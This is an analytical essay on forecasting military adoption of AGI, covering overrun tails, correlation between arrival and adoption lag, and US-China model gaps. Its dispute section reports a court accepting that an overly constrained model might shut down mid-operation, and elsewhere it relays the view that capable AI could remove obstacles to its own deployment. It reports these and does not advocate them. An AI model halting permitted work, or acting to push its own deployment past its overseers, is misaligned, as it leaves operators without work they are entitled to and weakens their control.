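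Schedule delays matter more than cost overruns for an adoption lag, and they had a lighter tail. In the 962 projects with schedule data, α was 2.3, so the mean and variance are both finite. According to this fit, about 2% of the projects that ran more than 8% late took over six times as long as planned, and 0.6% took over ten times as long. This tail is heavier than anything in the weapon programmes and much lighter than the α = 1 curve in the earlier tables.

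Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns come from dependencies between components, where a fault in one part forces changes in others. They simulated projects with 300 components, let one component overrun, and passed the problem on to everything connected to it. The total overruns followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but it is weak evidence that real projects overrun this way, because the researchers included two highly connected components and allowed a single fault to multiply a component's cost by up to 280 times. The mechanism does fit the military case, since armed forces that connect an AGI to hundreds of old command, logistics and intelligence systems would have many such dependencies.

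Later studies differ on how unusual IT is. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types of project and finds that only IT has an α of 1 or less. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) uses a data set of 11,011 projects and puts α at 0.97 for most project types pooled together and at 2.63 for those it calls modular. The findings may be compatible, because a pool takes on the tail of its heaviest-tailed part, so IT projects could lower the α of the whole pool. If these differences carry over to the armed forces, mass-produced drones would have fewer extreme delays than a bespoke command-and-control system. Adoption through software, which has the shortest median lag in the illustrative mix, might then also have the heaviest tail.

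### How little a small sample shows

An estimate of α depends only on the cases in the tail, and its standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of their number. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had 495 projects in their tail, according to a later *Author's clarification* (2023), so the standard error was 1.3 / √495 = 0.06. With the same estimate from 10 cases, it would be 0.41, and the 95% range would run from about 0.5 to 2.1. The lower end implies an infinite mean and the upper end a finite variance, so a sample this small can't establish whether the mean or the variance is finite.

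Even with 495 cases, an analyst still has to choose where the tail begins. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues resampled their data, the number of projects in the tail averaged 791, with a standard deviation of 485.

Defence data sets are much smaller. If the lags of 20 armed forces follow one of the three curves with a median of 5 years, the chance that none exceeds 30 years is 73% with the exponential, 47% with the lognormal and 18% with the power law. A record with no lags over 30 years would therefore favour the exponential over the power law by only about four to one. Even that evidence would require a record that covers decades and includes forces that have not yet adopted.

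The same problem arises with data from real programmes. In *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* (2025), Marquis, White and colleagues compared curves for the cost growth of about 60 aircraft development programmes. A lognormal fitted slightly better than a Weibull, whose tail can be lighter than an exponential's, but both departed from the data in the right tail, which is the part that matters here.

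Etemadi (2021), in *Schedule Risks Associated with Middle Tier Acquisition*, estimated how long programmes on the Pentagon's five-year pathway would take. A normal curve gave a 2.7% chance of exceeding five years, a Weibull curve 20%, and a regression on programme budgets 47%. The chance of exceeding eight years was 0.2% with the Weibull and 4.3% with the regression, about 20 times as high. All the programmes were recent and none had yet reported a delay past five years, so most of the difference came from the choice of model.

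### Cancelled and replaced

Armed forces seldom let a failing project run for 30 years. They cancel it or buy something newer that does the same job, and either step can prevent the long lags that a power law predicts.

Suppose lags follow the power law with α = 1, but a military abandons any attempt unfinished after 12 years and starts a new one, whose length is drawn independently from the same curve. For the total to exceed 30 years, the first two attempts must fail, each with a chance of 2.5 / 12 = 20.8%, and the third must take more than 6 years, which has a chance of 2.5 / 6 = 41.7%. The combined chance is 0.208 × 0.208 × 0.417 = 1.8%, compared with 8.3% without restarts. The chance of exceeding 60 years falls from 4.2% to 0.04%. Every further 12 years multiplies the probability by 20.8%, so the tail is no longer heavy.

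The overrun data can't show whether this happens, because they leave out cancelled projects. Jones and colleagues removed 26 terminated programmes, and Light and colleagues also excluded cancelled ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on terminated projects, but argue that including them would make the record of IT projects look worse. That is plausible for cost, but the effect on a military adoption lag depends on what replaces the cancelled programme. A quick successor shortens the lag, while the lack of a successor adds to the chance that adoption never happens.

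The weakest assumption in the calculation is that a new attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the obstacle is an institution that resists change, as Ruzic argues about the United States, or an enemy that keeps finding countermeasures, as Weisiger expects, it will hinder the second attempt too. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an obstacle that defeats every attempt for decades. The chance of a lag above 30 years is then 10% + 0.9 × 1.8% = 11.6%, higher than the 8.3% from the power law without restarts.

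Similar reasoning applies to projects that run in parallel. If two independent projects each follow the power law and either would be enough to change the balance, the chance that both take more than 30 years is 8.3% × 8.3% = 0.7%. If the shift needs both, such as a planning system and the drones that carry out its plans, the chance that at least one takes that long is 16%. The probability of a very long lag L therefore depends on how many projects must succeed and whether one obstacle could block them all. These factors can change the probability as much as the choice between a lognormal and a power law, and people who know the armed forces can help to assess them.

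## Would an early AGI also be adopted faster, and how much does that matter?

The baseline calculation treats the arrival date (T) and the lag (L) as independent, so an AGI that arrives in 2027 has the same chances of quick or slow adoption as one that arrives in 2045. That is hard to believe, because whatever brings AGI early may also change how armed forces adopt it. T and L are *positively correlated* if early arrival tends to go with a short lag, and *negatively correlated* if it tends to go with a long one. There are reasonable arguments for both signs and very little data. In the running example, the correlation greatly changes the chance of a shift by 2029 but moves the median date by two years at most.

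### Why armed forces might adopt an early AGI quickly

Money and rivalry could shorten both the wait for AGI and the time militaries take to adopt it. A government that fears a rival's AI will probably spend more on computers, sign contracts with AI companies sooner and press its commanders to use what they receive. The data centres that train a model can also run it afterwards. If AGI arrives late because investors lost interest, generals will probably have lost interest too, which would slow adoption.

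An AGI that arrives soon would also probably come from one of today's AI companies, several of which already deliver models to the Pentagon as software updates. One that arrives in 2045 might come from a company with no military contracts, or need computers that militaries don't have.

AI may also help with its own adoption. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect rapid diffusion argue that very capable systems could adapt to the organisation using them, remove obstacles to their own deployment and learn on the job. But this would create a positive correlation between arrival date and L only if an early AGI helped more than a late one. If every AGI helped equally, L would be shorter for all arrival dates.

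An early AGI might also be adopted faster, given why Lifland and colleagues expect one. Their forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, and METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration. If AGI comes in 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research, it should keep improving quickly. Within a year or two, armed forces could have a system well beyond AGI to rewrite old software and connect their databases. An AGI that arrived in 2045 would more likely be the product of slow progress and might improve slowly afterwards.

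This argument is weakest where it generalizes from an AI company to an army. An AI company is about the best place for AI to speed up work, since much of the work is code, tests quickly show whether it runs, and managers can change procedures without a legislature's approval. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also rough, as METR would not have been surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

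### Why armed forces might adopt an early AGI slowly

If AGI arrives in 2027, armed forces will be much as they are now. They have few robots, their data sit in systems that don't connect, and their major weapon programmes take over 12 years. If it arrives in 2045, they will have had 18 more years to buy drones, clean up data and train people.

Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect slow diffusion stress obstacles that don't depend on how capable the AI is. Robots, factories and infrastructure take time to build, and regulation, liability, organisational change and public opposition cause further delay. Economists also describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a new general-purpose technology needs a long period of complementary investment before the gains appear. If AGI arrived early, armed forces would have made little of that investment.

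The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past technological revolutions, the balance between great powers depended less on who pioneered a technology than on who built the institutions to spread it through the economy. Such institutions take years to build, which favours faster adoption if AGI arrives late.

Training takes time too. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The models in both studies are now badly out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. But they still suggest that users may need a lot of practice before they can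 tell when a new system is helping. An army that receives AGI next year would have to get that practice after the system arrives.

The process that brings AGI early could also lengthen the adoption lag. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario of *rapid takeoff*, in which AI automates AI research and makes years of progress within months, before anyone outside the laboratories uses the results. Armed forces would then go directly from today's office assistants to AGI. With gradual progress, they could adopt each generation of models, and AGI would be a small step from the last one.

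Militaries may also have less reason to trust an early AGI. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend). If AGI arrives before that problem is solved, a careful general would keep it away from weapons and command systems. A later arrival would leave more time for alignment research.

All this assumes that armed forces would use the extra years, which isn't certain. They tend to hurry when a threat is close, and it's hard to prepare for a technology whose form nobody knows yet. Extra years would help most if armed forces were using weaker AI throughout them.

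### When a government and its supplier disagree

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how politics can hold up the use of a system that already works. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

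The department missed that deadline. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that relays the BBC. The delay arose because several systems relied on the model, including Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform the Pentagon uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

It is less clear that the dispute slowed military use of AI overall. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals and combatant commanders were suddenly calling small defence AI companies. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He has a commercial reason to say so, but no public evidence contradicts him. The clearest downside is the engineering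 work needed to regain roughly the same abilities.

A similar dispute over the first AGI could do much more harm. In 2026 the Pentagon could choose among several companies with good models, but for a while after AGI arrives, only one company might have it. That seems more likely if AGI comes early through AI-driven research, since the leading company's advantage could then grow quickly.

Time would also remove some grounds for disagreement. Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This objection should weaken as AI becomes more reliable, so a late AGI is less likely to face it. The company's objection to domestic surveillance is about fundamental rights, so better models wouldn't change it.

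Court rulings may add uncertainty without settling the matter. A federal judge struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a second by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation and cause the operation to fail. A government that fears this might keep an AGI out of critical systems even if the company were willing to supply it.

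### Preparation against speed

The two cases can be put into one formula. Suppose adoption takes W years of work at today's pace, and AGI arrives t years from now. Until then, armed forces do the work at a fraction p of that pace. After arrival, AI makes the rest go a times as fast. The lag is then

L = (W − p × t) / a.

With W = 12 years and p = 0.5, both invented, 11.5 years of work remain if AGI arrives after one year, and 7.5 remain if it arrives after nine. Without any help from AI (a = 1), the lags equal the remaining work, so the early AGI has the longer lag and the correlation between arrival time and lag is negative. If the early AGI makes the work four times as fast and the late one makes it only twice as fast, the lags are 2.9 and 3.75 years, and the correlation is positive.

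The sign changes when the early AGI speeds up the work 11.5 / 7.5 = 1.53 times as much as the late one does. People who disagree about the correlation could argue about that ratio instead, which is easier.

Early arrival can still bring the shift forward when the correlation is negative. With a = 1 in both cases, the early AGI changes the balance after 1 + 11.5 = 12.5 years and the late one after 9 + 7.5 = 16.5 years. The early AGI's head start shrinks from eight years to four.

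The value of a probably depends on what the shift requires. If better planning, intelligence and cyber operations are enough, most of the remaining work is code, documents and approvals, where a fast-improving AI could help a great deal. If the shift requires new submarines, the pace depends on shipyards and a may stay close to 1. The correlation therefore seems likely to be positive in the software-like case and negative in the major-programme case. Its overall sign depends on how forecasters weight the cases, which they already have to do for L.

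### War, neighbours and the speed of adoption

The claim that danger makes states adopt weapons faster has more data behind it than any other part of this argument. In the 2025 draft of their article on arms technology, Hariri and Wingender estimated how much sooner states adopted a weapon under various conditions. They used 1,064 pairs of a state and a technology, and compared states that faced the same technology.

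One condition was a war in the ten years after the weapon first appeared anywhere. Another was that a neighbour, defined as a country that shares a land border or lies within 24 miles by sea, adopted the weapon in those ten years. The table shows how many years sooner adoption came.

| Condition | On its own | With the other conditions | Also allowing for fixed differences between states |
|---|---|---|---|
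| State at war | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Neighbour adopted | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median material capabilities | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Above-median GDP per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

The first column compares all states, so it mixes the effect of war with other differences between states that fight and states that don't. The last column removes differences that stay constant over time, such as France being richer than Paraguay throughout. Only war and a neighbour's adoption remain statistically significant there, and their 95% ranges are wide, at about 0.7 to 4.3 years and 1.5 to 4.9 years respectively.

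These results support the claim that external pressure shortens adoption, but they don't establish it. A war in the ninth year counts even if the state adopted the weapon in the third, so in some cases adoption came before the war and may have encouraged it. The same problem affects neighbours, since if two rivals both adopt a weapon within ten years, each counts as a reason for the other's adoption.

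The sample also includes many small and poor states with long lags, so a great power that usually adopts within five to ten years may be able to cut fewer years from its lag. Correlates of War has released version 1.1 of the data since the draft, so the current estimates may differ.

The regression's most important limit is that it can't show whether weapons that arrive early spread faster, because it compares states that face the same technology and so removes any effect of when that technology appeared. To get a positive correlation between T and L, one has to assume that rivalry also brings AGI forward. That's plausible, but this data set contains no evidence for it.

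A rough calculation shows how strongly rivalry could link early AGI to a short lag. Suppose half of all possible futures are tense, AGI arrives early in exactly those, and tension cuts the lag by 2.5 years. The average lag in each half is then 1.25 years from the overall mean. The standard deviation of L in the running example is 8.1 years, so the correlation between early arrival and a short lag is 1.25 / 8.1 = 0.15. A cut of 3.2 years gives 0.20, and the uncontrolled estimate of 7 years gives 0.43. Real futures wouldn't divide so neatly, so the controlled estimates suggest a weak positive link from rivalry.

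### How far a link can move the shift date

In the running example, we can bound the effect of correlation without knowing its true value. In a *perfect positive ordering*, lags increase with AGI arrival date, so the earliest arrivals get the shortest lags. A *perfect negative ordering* reverses this, giving the earliest arrivals the longest lags. Neither ordering changes the distribution of T or L, only how their values are paired.

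| Share of futures | T | L, positive ordering | S | L, negative ordering | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2 | 2029 | 30 | 2057 |
| 20% | 2027 | 2 | 2029 | 12 | 2039 |
| 10% | 2027 | 5 | 2032 | 5 | 2032 |
| 30% | 2030 | 5 | 2035 | 5 | 2035 |
| 20% | 2035 | 12 | 2047 | 2 | 2037 |
| 10% | 2045 | 30 | 2075 | 2 | 2047 |

Adding up the shares gives the distribution of S in each case, with the independent result between them.

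| | Perfect positive | Independent | Perfect negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 2029 | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Shift by 2035 | 70% | 49% | 40% |
| Median | 2035 | 2037 | 2037 |
| Mean | 2039.3 | 2039.3 | 2039.3 |
| Shift after 2060 | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 13.5 years | 9.8 years | 7.0 years |

The mean date of the shift is the same whatever the correlation between arrival date and lag, because the two means simply add. The median moves by at most two years, but the extremes change far more. The chance of a shift by 2029 rises from zero to 30%, and the chance of one after 2060 rises from zero to 10%. A positive correlation makes both very early and very late shifts more likely, while a negative one makes the arrival date and the lag partly cancel out.

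The chance of a shift by 2035 changes noticeably, from 40% to 70%. Compared with independence, a perfect positive link raises that chance by less than half, but it makes a shift by 2029 two and a half times as likely and a shift after 2060 more than three times as likely.

If an earlier AGI is always adopted faster (perfect positive ordering), each percentile of S is the sum of the same percentiles of the arrival date and the lag. The median of S is 2030 + 5 = 2035, and its 90th percentile is 2035 + 12 = 2047. Someone who adds a median lag to a median arrival date is therefore assuming this ordering, probably without noticing.

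Smooth curves give similar results at the early end. With the lognormal fitted to the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast and the illustrative mix of lags, the chance of a shift by the end of 2029 is about 21% with perfect positive ordering, 8% with independence and zero with perfect negative ordering. The median dates for the same three cases are the end of 2035, late 2038 and around the start of 2039. The chance of a shift after 2060 varies less, from about 13% to 8%, because most of it comes from AGI arriving very late, which a short lag can't offset.

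The correlation between AGI's arrival date T and the adoption lag L matters most once AGI is known to have arrived early. If AGI arrives in 2027, the chance of a shift by 2032 is 70% when T and L are independent. It rises to 100% if earlier arrival always means a shorter lag, and falls to 25% if earlier arrival always means a longer one. A planner who can ignore the sign of the correlation today would urgently need to know it if AGI arrived early.

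### A few named worlds

The simplest way to link the arrival date T and the adoption lag L is to describe a few possible worlds and give each its own distributions for T and L. The two are independent within each world, and the correlation comes from not knowing which world is the real one.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely, a *race* world with heavy investment and tense relations between great powers, and a *drift* world in which funding and attention decline. The figures below are invented, but they average to the distributions in the running example, so any change in S comes only from the link between arrival date and adoption lag.

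| | Race (50%) | Drift (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2027 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| T = 2030 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| T = 2035 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| T = 2045 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| L = 2 years | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| L = 5 years | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| L = 12 years | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| L = 30 years | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Within each world, we multiply the probabilities of the arrival date T and the lag L, as in the independent case, then average the two results to get the distribution of the shift date S. A shift by 2029 needs an arrival in 2027 and a two-year lag. The chance is 60% × 50% = 30% in the race world and 20% × 10% = 2% in the drift world, or 16% on average. The same steps give a 53% chance of a shift by 2035, a median of 2035 and a 5% chance of a shift after 2060. The median is 2032 in the race world and 2042 in the drift world.

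Named worlds also make the forecast easy to update. If AGI arrives in 2027, the race world becomes more likely, because the probability of that date is 60% in the race world and 20% in the drift world. The race world's weight rises from 50% to 0.5 × 60% / 40% = 75%. The chance of a lag of five years or less is 90% in the race world and 50% in the drift world, so the chance of a shift by 2032 is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, compared with 70% if the lag were independent of the arrival date.

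A forecaster who finds the negative case more convincing can add a *surprise* world, in which AI research speeds up inside one laboratory and the armed forces are unprepared, so T is early and L is long. The method's main advantage is that experts can debate whether such a world is plausible without estimating a correlation. Its main weakness is that the number of worlds and their weights are judgements, and a vivid story can get more weight than it deserves.

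### Linked random numbers

A *copula* specifies how often each percentile of one quantity occurs with each percentile of another. It changes how values of T and L are paired but not their separate distributions, so a forecaster can use one to link the two in a finished simulation.

Analysts usually measure the strength of the link with a *rank correlation*, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. It is 1 when the two quantities always rise together, −1 when one always falls as the other rises, and 0 when they are independent. The ordinary correlation coefficient is less convenient here because it depends on the shapes of the distributions. In the running example, it is 0.98 when the two always rise together but only −0.52 when one always falls as the other rises.

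The commonest recipe, the Gaussian copula, makes two linked draws from a bell curve and converts them into percentiles:

```
choose a rank correlation c between -1 and 1
r = 2 × sin(π × c / 6)

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw a and b independently from a standard bell curve
    y = r × a + √(1 − r²) × b
    u = share of the bell curve below a
    v = share of the bell curve below y
    T = the value of T at percentile u
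    L = the value of L at percentile v
    store S = T + L
```

With c = 0.5, r is 0.518. If a = −0.6 and b = −0.3, then u = 0.27, which gives an arrival in 2027. The linked value y is −0.57, so v = 0.28 and the lag is 2 years, which puts the shift in 2029. Without the link, v would depend only on b and would be 0.38, so the lag would be 5 years and the shift would come in 2032.

Applied to the running example, the recipe gives these results.

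| Rank correlation | Shift by 2029 | Shift by 2035 | Median | Shift after 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 56% | 2035 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 52% | 2035 | 4% |
| 0 | 12% | 49% | 2037 | 3% |
| −0.5 | 5% | 43% | 2037 | 0.5% |

A weak positive link of 0.2, about the size that the arms data suggest for rivalry, raises the chance of a shift by 2029 from 12% to 15%. Many ordinary disagreements about T have a larger effect. The link also moves the median to 2035, but only because the chance of a shift by then was already 49%.

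In a Gaussian copula, the link between arrival date and adoption lag weakens at the extremes. With a rank correlation of 0.5, if the arrival date is among the earliest 10%, the lag has a 33% chance of being among the shortest 10%. For the earliest and shortest 1%, the chance is only about 14%. If we expect a link because an all-out race would make both AGI and its adoption exceptionally quick, this copula understates the probability of the outcome that worries people. Some other copulas keep the link at the extremes, and so does an explicit race scenario.

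Nobody can measure the rank correlation between the arrival date T and the adoption lag L, because AGI will arrive only once, so the value has to come from judgement. Running the simulation with several values, including a negative one, is more informative than trying to find the right one.

### Equations with feedback

Named worlds and copulas both require the modeler to assume how AGI's arrival date and the adoption lag are related. A model can instead describe how capability and deployment affect each other and derive the correlation from that. Sytsma's study of decisive economic advantage is the best worked example, although it concerns the incomes of two rival blocs, not military adoption.

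The model follows the leader's advantage over the follower in AI quality (X), deployment (Z) and hardware (H), each measured as the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means parity, and a gap of 1.2 means that the leader has e^1.2 = 3.3 times as much. Three equations give the rate at which each gap changes per year:

- quality: φ + λₓX + β × min(Z, H)
- deployment: ξ + ρX + λ_zZ − τ × max(0, Z − H)
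- hardware: ψ + μY + λₕH

φ, ξ and ψ represent a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each λ describes how a gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up, and −0.14, for example, halves it in about five years. ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use, and β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI. Y is the income gap, and μ converts extra income into extra hardware.

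A hardware shortage enters the model in two places. Suppose the leader could use 3.3 times as much AI as the follower (Z = 1.2) but has only 1.65 times the hardware (H = 0.5). With τ = 0.5, the shortage slows the growth of the deployment gap by 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.5) = 0.35 a year. The quality equation also uses the smaller of Z and H, because a bloc learns only from AI that it can run. The military equivalent is an AGI that arrives before there are enough computers or drones to use it.

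When hardware is plentiful, the quality gap and the deployment gap grow together whenever β × ρ is larger than λₓ × λ_z, even if each gap would shrink by itself. If each would halve every five years by itself, the threshold is 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02, so β and ρ of 0.15 each would be enough. Sytsma calls this a flywheel, in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use improves the AI. A bloc with this feedback can widen its lead without self-improving AI.

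Sytsma simulated 4,000 possible 20-year futures, drawing each parameter at random from a wide range. In about a fifth of them, the leader and follower returned towards parity, however long the head start was. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39–46% of the futures with a three-month head start and in 58–62% with a two-year one. In the other futures that diverged, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

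Of the 2,024 extreme outcomes, 1,942 had a positive λₓ, which means that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Another 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware, and only 2 came from the flywheel alone, because hardware usually limited the growth of deployment.

These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, a range that by itself makes five in eight draws positive. The upper end comes from a short chain of assumptions about how much AI could speed up software research and how much of the gain would stay with the leader. Both β and ρ vary uniformly from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them. With the five-year halving times above, only about one in ten pairs of β and ρ would fall below the flywheel's threshold. The simulations are good evidence about which mechanisms can produce a lasting lead, but not about how likely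 one is.

Sytsma drew all the parameters independently, but AI capability and adoption are still correlated in the results because the model's equations connect them. A future with a high ρ has both better AI and wider use, though a low hardware ceiling weakens this link. The model therefore includes both arguments about an early AGI, that capability speeds up its own adoption and that physical shortages hold it back, and their relative strength depends on the parameters.

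The model can't give T or L directly. It tracks gaps between blocs, so two blocs that both adopt AGI quickly look the same as two that both adopt it slowly. Sytsma also leaves open whether an economic lead would become a military one, which he says depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice.

A military version would track levels in one country instead of gaps between two. One equation would describe AI capability, another the share of forces able to use it, and a third the stock of computers, drones and trained people. T would be the year capability passes the AGI definition, and S the year fielded use passes the level needed to change the military balance. The modeller would run the model thousands of times to estimate the correlation between T and the lag, S − T. Nobody seems to have built such a model, and the hardest part would be finding data on how quickly trained people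 and usable equipment accumulate in peacetime.

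## What changes when two rival states are adopting at once?

A military balance depends on both forces, so a state that finishes adopting AGI in 2032 gains far less if its rival finishes in 2033 than if the rival takes until 2045. The gap between the two shift dates is therefore often the more useful quantity. Part of that gap is easier to forecast than S because it does not depend on the arrival date.

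### The gap between two dates

Call the state that gets AGI first the leader. Its rival gets an equivalent system after a *delay*, D. Each state has its own lag and its own shift date, the year in which its forces would change the balance if the other side had not adopted AGI. The gap between the two dates is

G = (T + D + rival's lag) − (T + leader's lag) = D + rival's lag − leader's lag.

Suppose the rival gets AGI six months after the leader, then takes three years to adopt it while the leader takes five. The gap between their adoption dates is 0.5 + 3 − 5 = −1.5 years, so the rival finishes adopting it a year and a half before the leader.

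The arrival date T appears in both states' adoption dates, so it cancels out of the gap between them. If both states get AGI on the same day, the delay D is zero and the gap is just the difference between their lags. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can therefore agree on the gap, provided the delay and the lags don't depend on the arrival date. But they may well depend on it. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull further ahead of foreign competitors, and a delay observed in 2026 is poor evidence about the delay in 2045.

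### Two lags from the running example

Suppose both states get AGI at the same time, and each draws its lag independently from the running example's table. They finish together if both take 2, 5, 12 or 30 years, which has a chance of 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30%. The other pairs give these gaps:

| Lags | Gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 years | 30% |
| 2 and 5 years | 3 years | 24% |
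| 5 and 12 years | 7 years | 16% |
| 2 and 12 years | 10 years | 12% |
| 12 and 30 years | 18 years | 4% |
| 5 and 30 years | 25 years | 8% |
| 2 and 30 years | 28 years | 6% |

The last four rows add up to a 30% chance of a gap of ten years or more between two states with identical prospects and equal access to the AI. The median gap is 3 years and the mean is 7.4 years.

The 30% chance of a tie is partly due to the table's coarse steps. With the smooth illustrative mix of lags, the two states finish within a year of each other about 14% of the time.

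### Why the faster of two is faster than the typical one

Any particular state has a 30% chance of finishing adoption within two years. If two states adopt independently, the chance that neither finishes by then is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the chance that at least one does is 51%. With five such states it would be 83%, even though no individual state is any faster.

Adding the shorter of the two states' adoption lags to the AGI arrival date gives the date when the first state completes adoption. Adding the longer lag gives the date when both have completed it.

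| | State named in advance | At least one of two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| By 2035 | 49% | 64% | 34% |
| Median | 2037 | 2032 | 2040 |
| After 2050 | 12% | 2% | 22% |

The balance could first move in 2032, five years before the 2037 date that an American planner gets by forecasting only the American date. If the two states have the same prospects, the rival is as likely as the United States to move it first.

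The two outer medians, 2032 and 2040, are eight years apart, but the median gap is only three years. The gap therefore has to be computed from the lags, not by subtracting one median from the other.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best evidence about D is how long Chinese models take to match American ones. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in an evaluation published in May. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the gap was six to twelve months, until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

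The latest figure, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is shorter. The paper counts the days since a public proprietary model first matched the open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which includes unpublished tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put models with downloadable weights 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

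The delay also varies by capability, and soldiers care about some capabilities more than others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open model trailed the frontier by four months on narrow hacking tasks and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The overall gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 then did better than that model but remained well short of the frontier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

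All these figures are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. D depends instead on when the follower will reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), shows that the two can differ a lot. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward-looking measure. But on Moonshot's trend, its models would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, until late December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's release.

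Backward-looking figures understate D because the leader was improving faster. Anthropic's score had been rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8. At those rates, Anthropic opens an 8-point gap in 3.8 months, and Moonshot needs 7 months to close it. If AI research speeds up inside the leading company, these figures will understate D by more.

That forecast seems to have been too slow, though. By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5, a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, on the index Raschka uses. That was seven months after Mythos Preview came out and about seven weeks earlier than forecast. The comparison is loose because the two indexes weigh different skills.

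Unreleased models add a further error of unknown size. T starts when a system exists, which can be before its release. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before it was released. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) that Chinese companies may also hold back models. For an AGI that arrives soon, a delay of three to nine months seems a reasonable central range, with a real chance of more than a year.

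### Which armed forces would adopt faster?

Such a delay is small compared with the possible difference between the two states' adoption lags. The Cipher Brief article calls the American lead in models effectively meaningless for the military, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But there is little evidence on which side absorbs AI faster, and most of it concerns intentions.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and describes an army that favours prototypes and rapid acquisition. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that many of the documents set short development times that allow cheap testing, and that the state pays civilian firms to adapt their products for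 military use. These requests show what the army wants to buy, but not whether the products arrived or whether any unit changed how it fights.

China may also be preparing better for AGI, even though it will get it later. Its policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than to reach AGI, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If armed forces can complete part of the adoption with weaker AI, that policy could produce a longer D and a shorter lag. The Pentagon has moved in the same direction. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the Pentagon now treats the speed of diffusion as the decisive variable.

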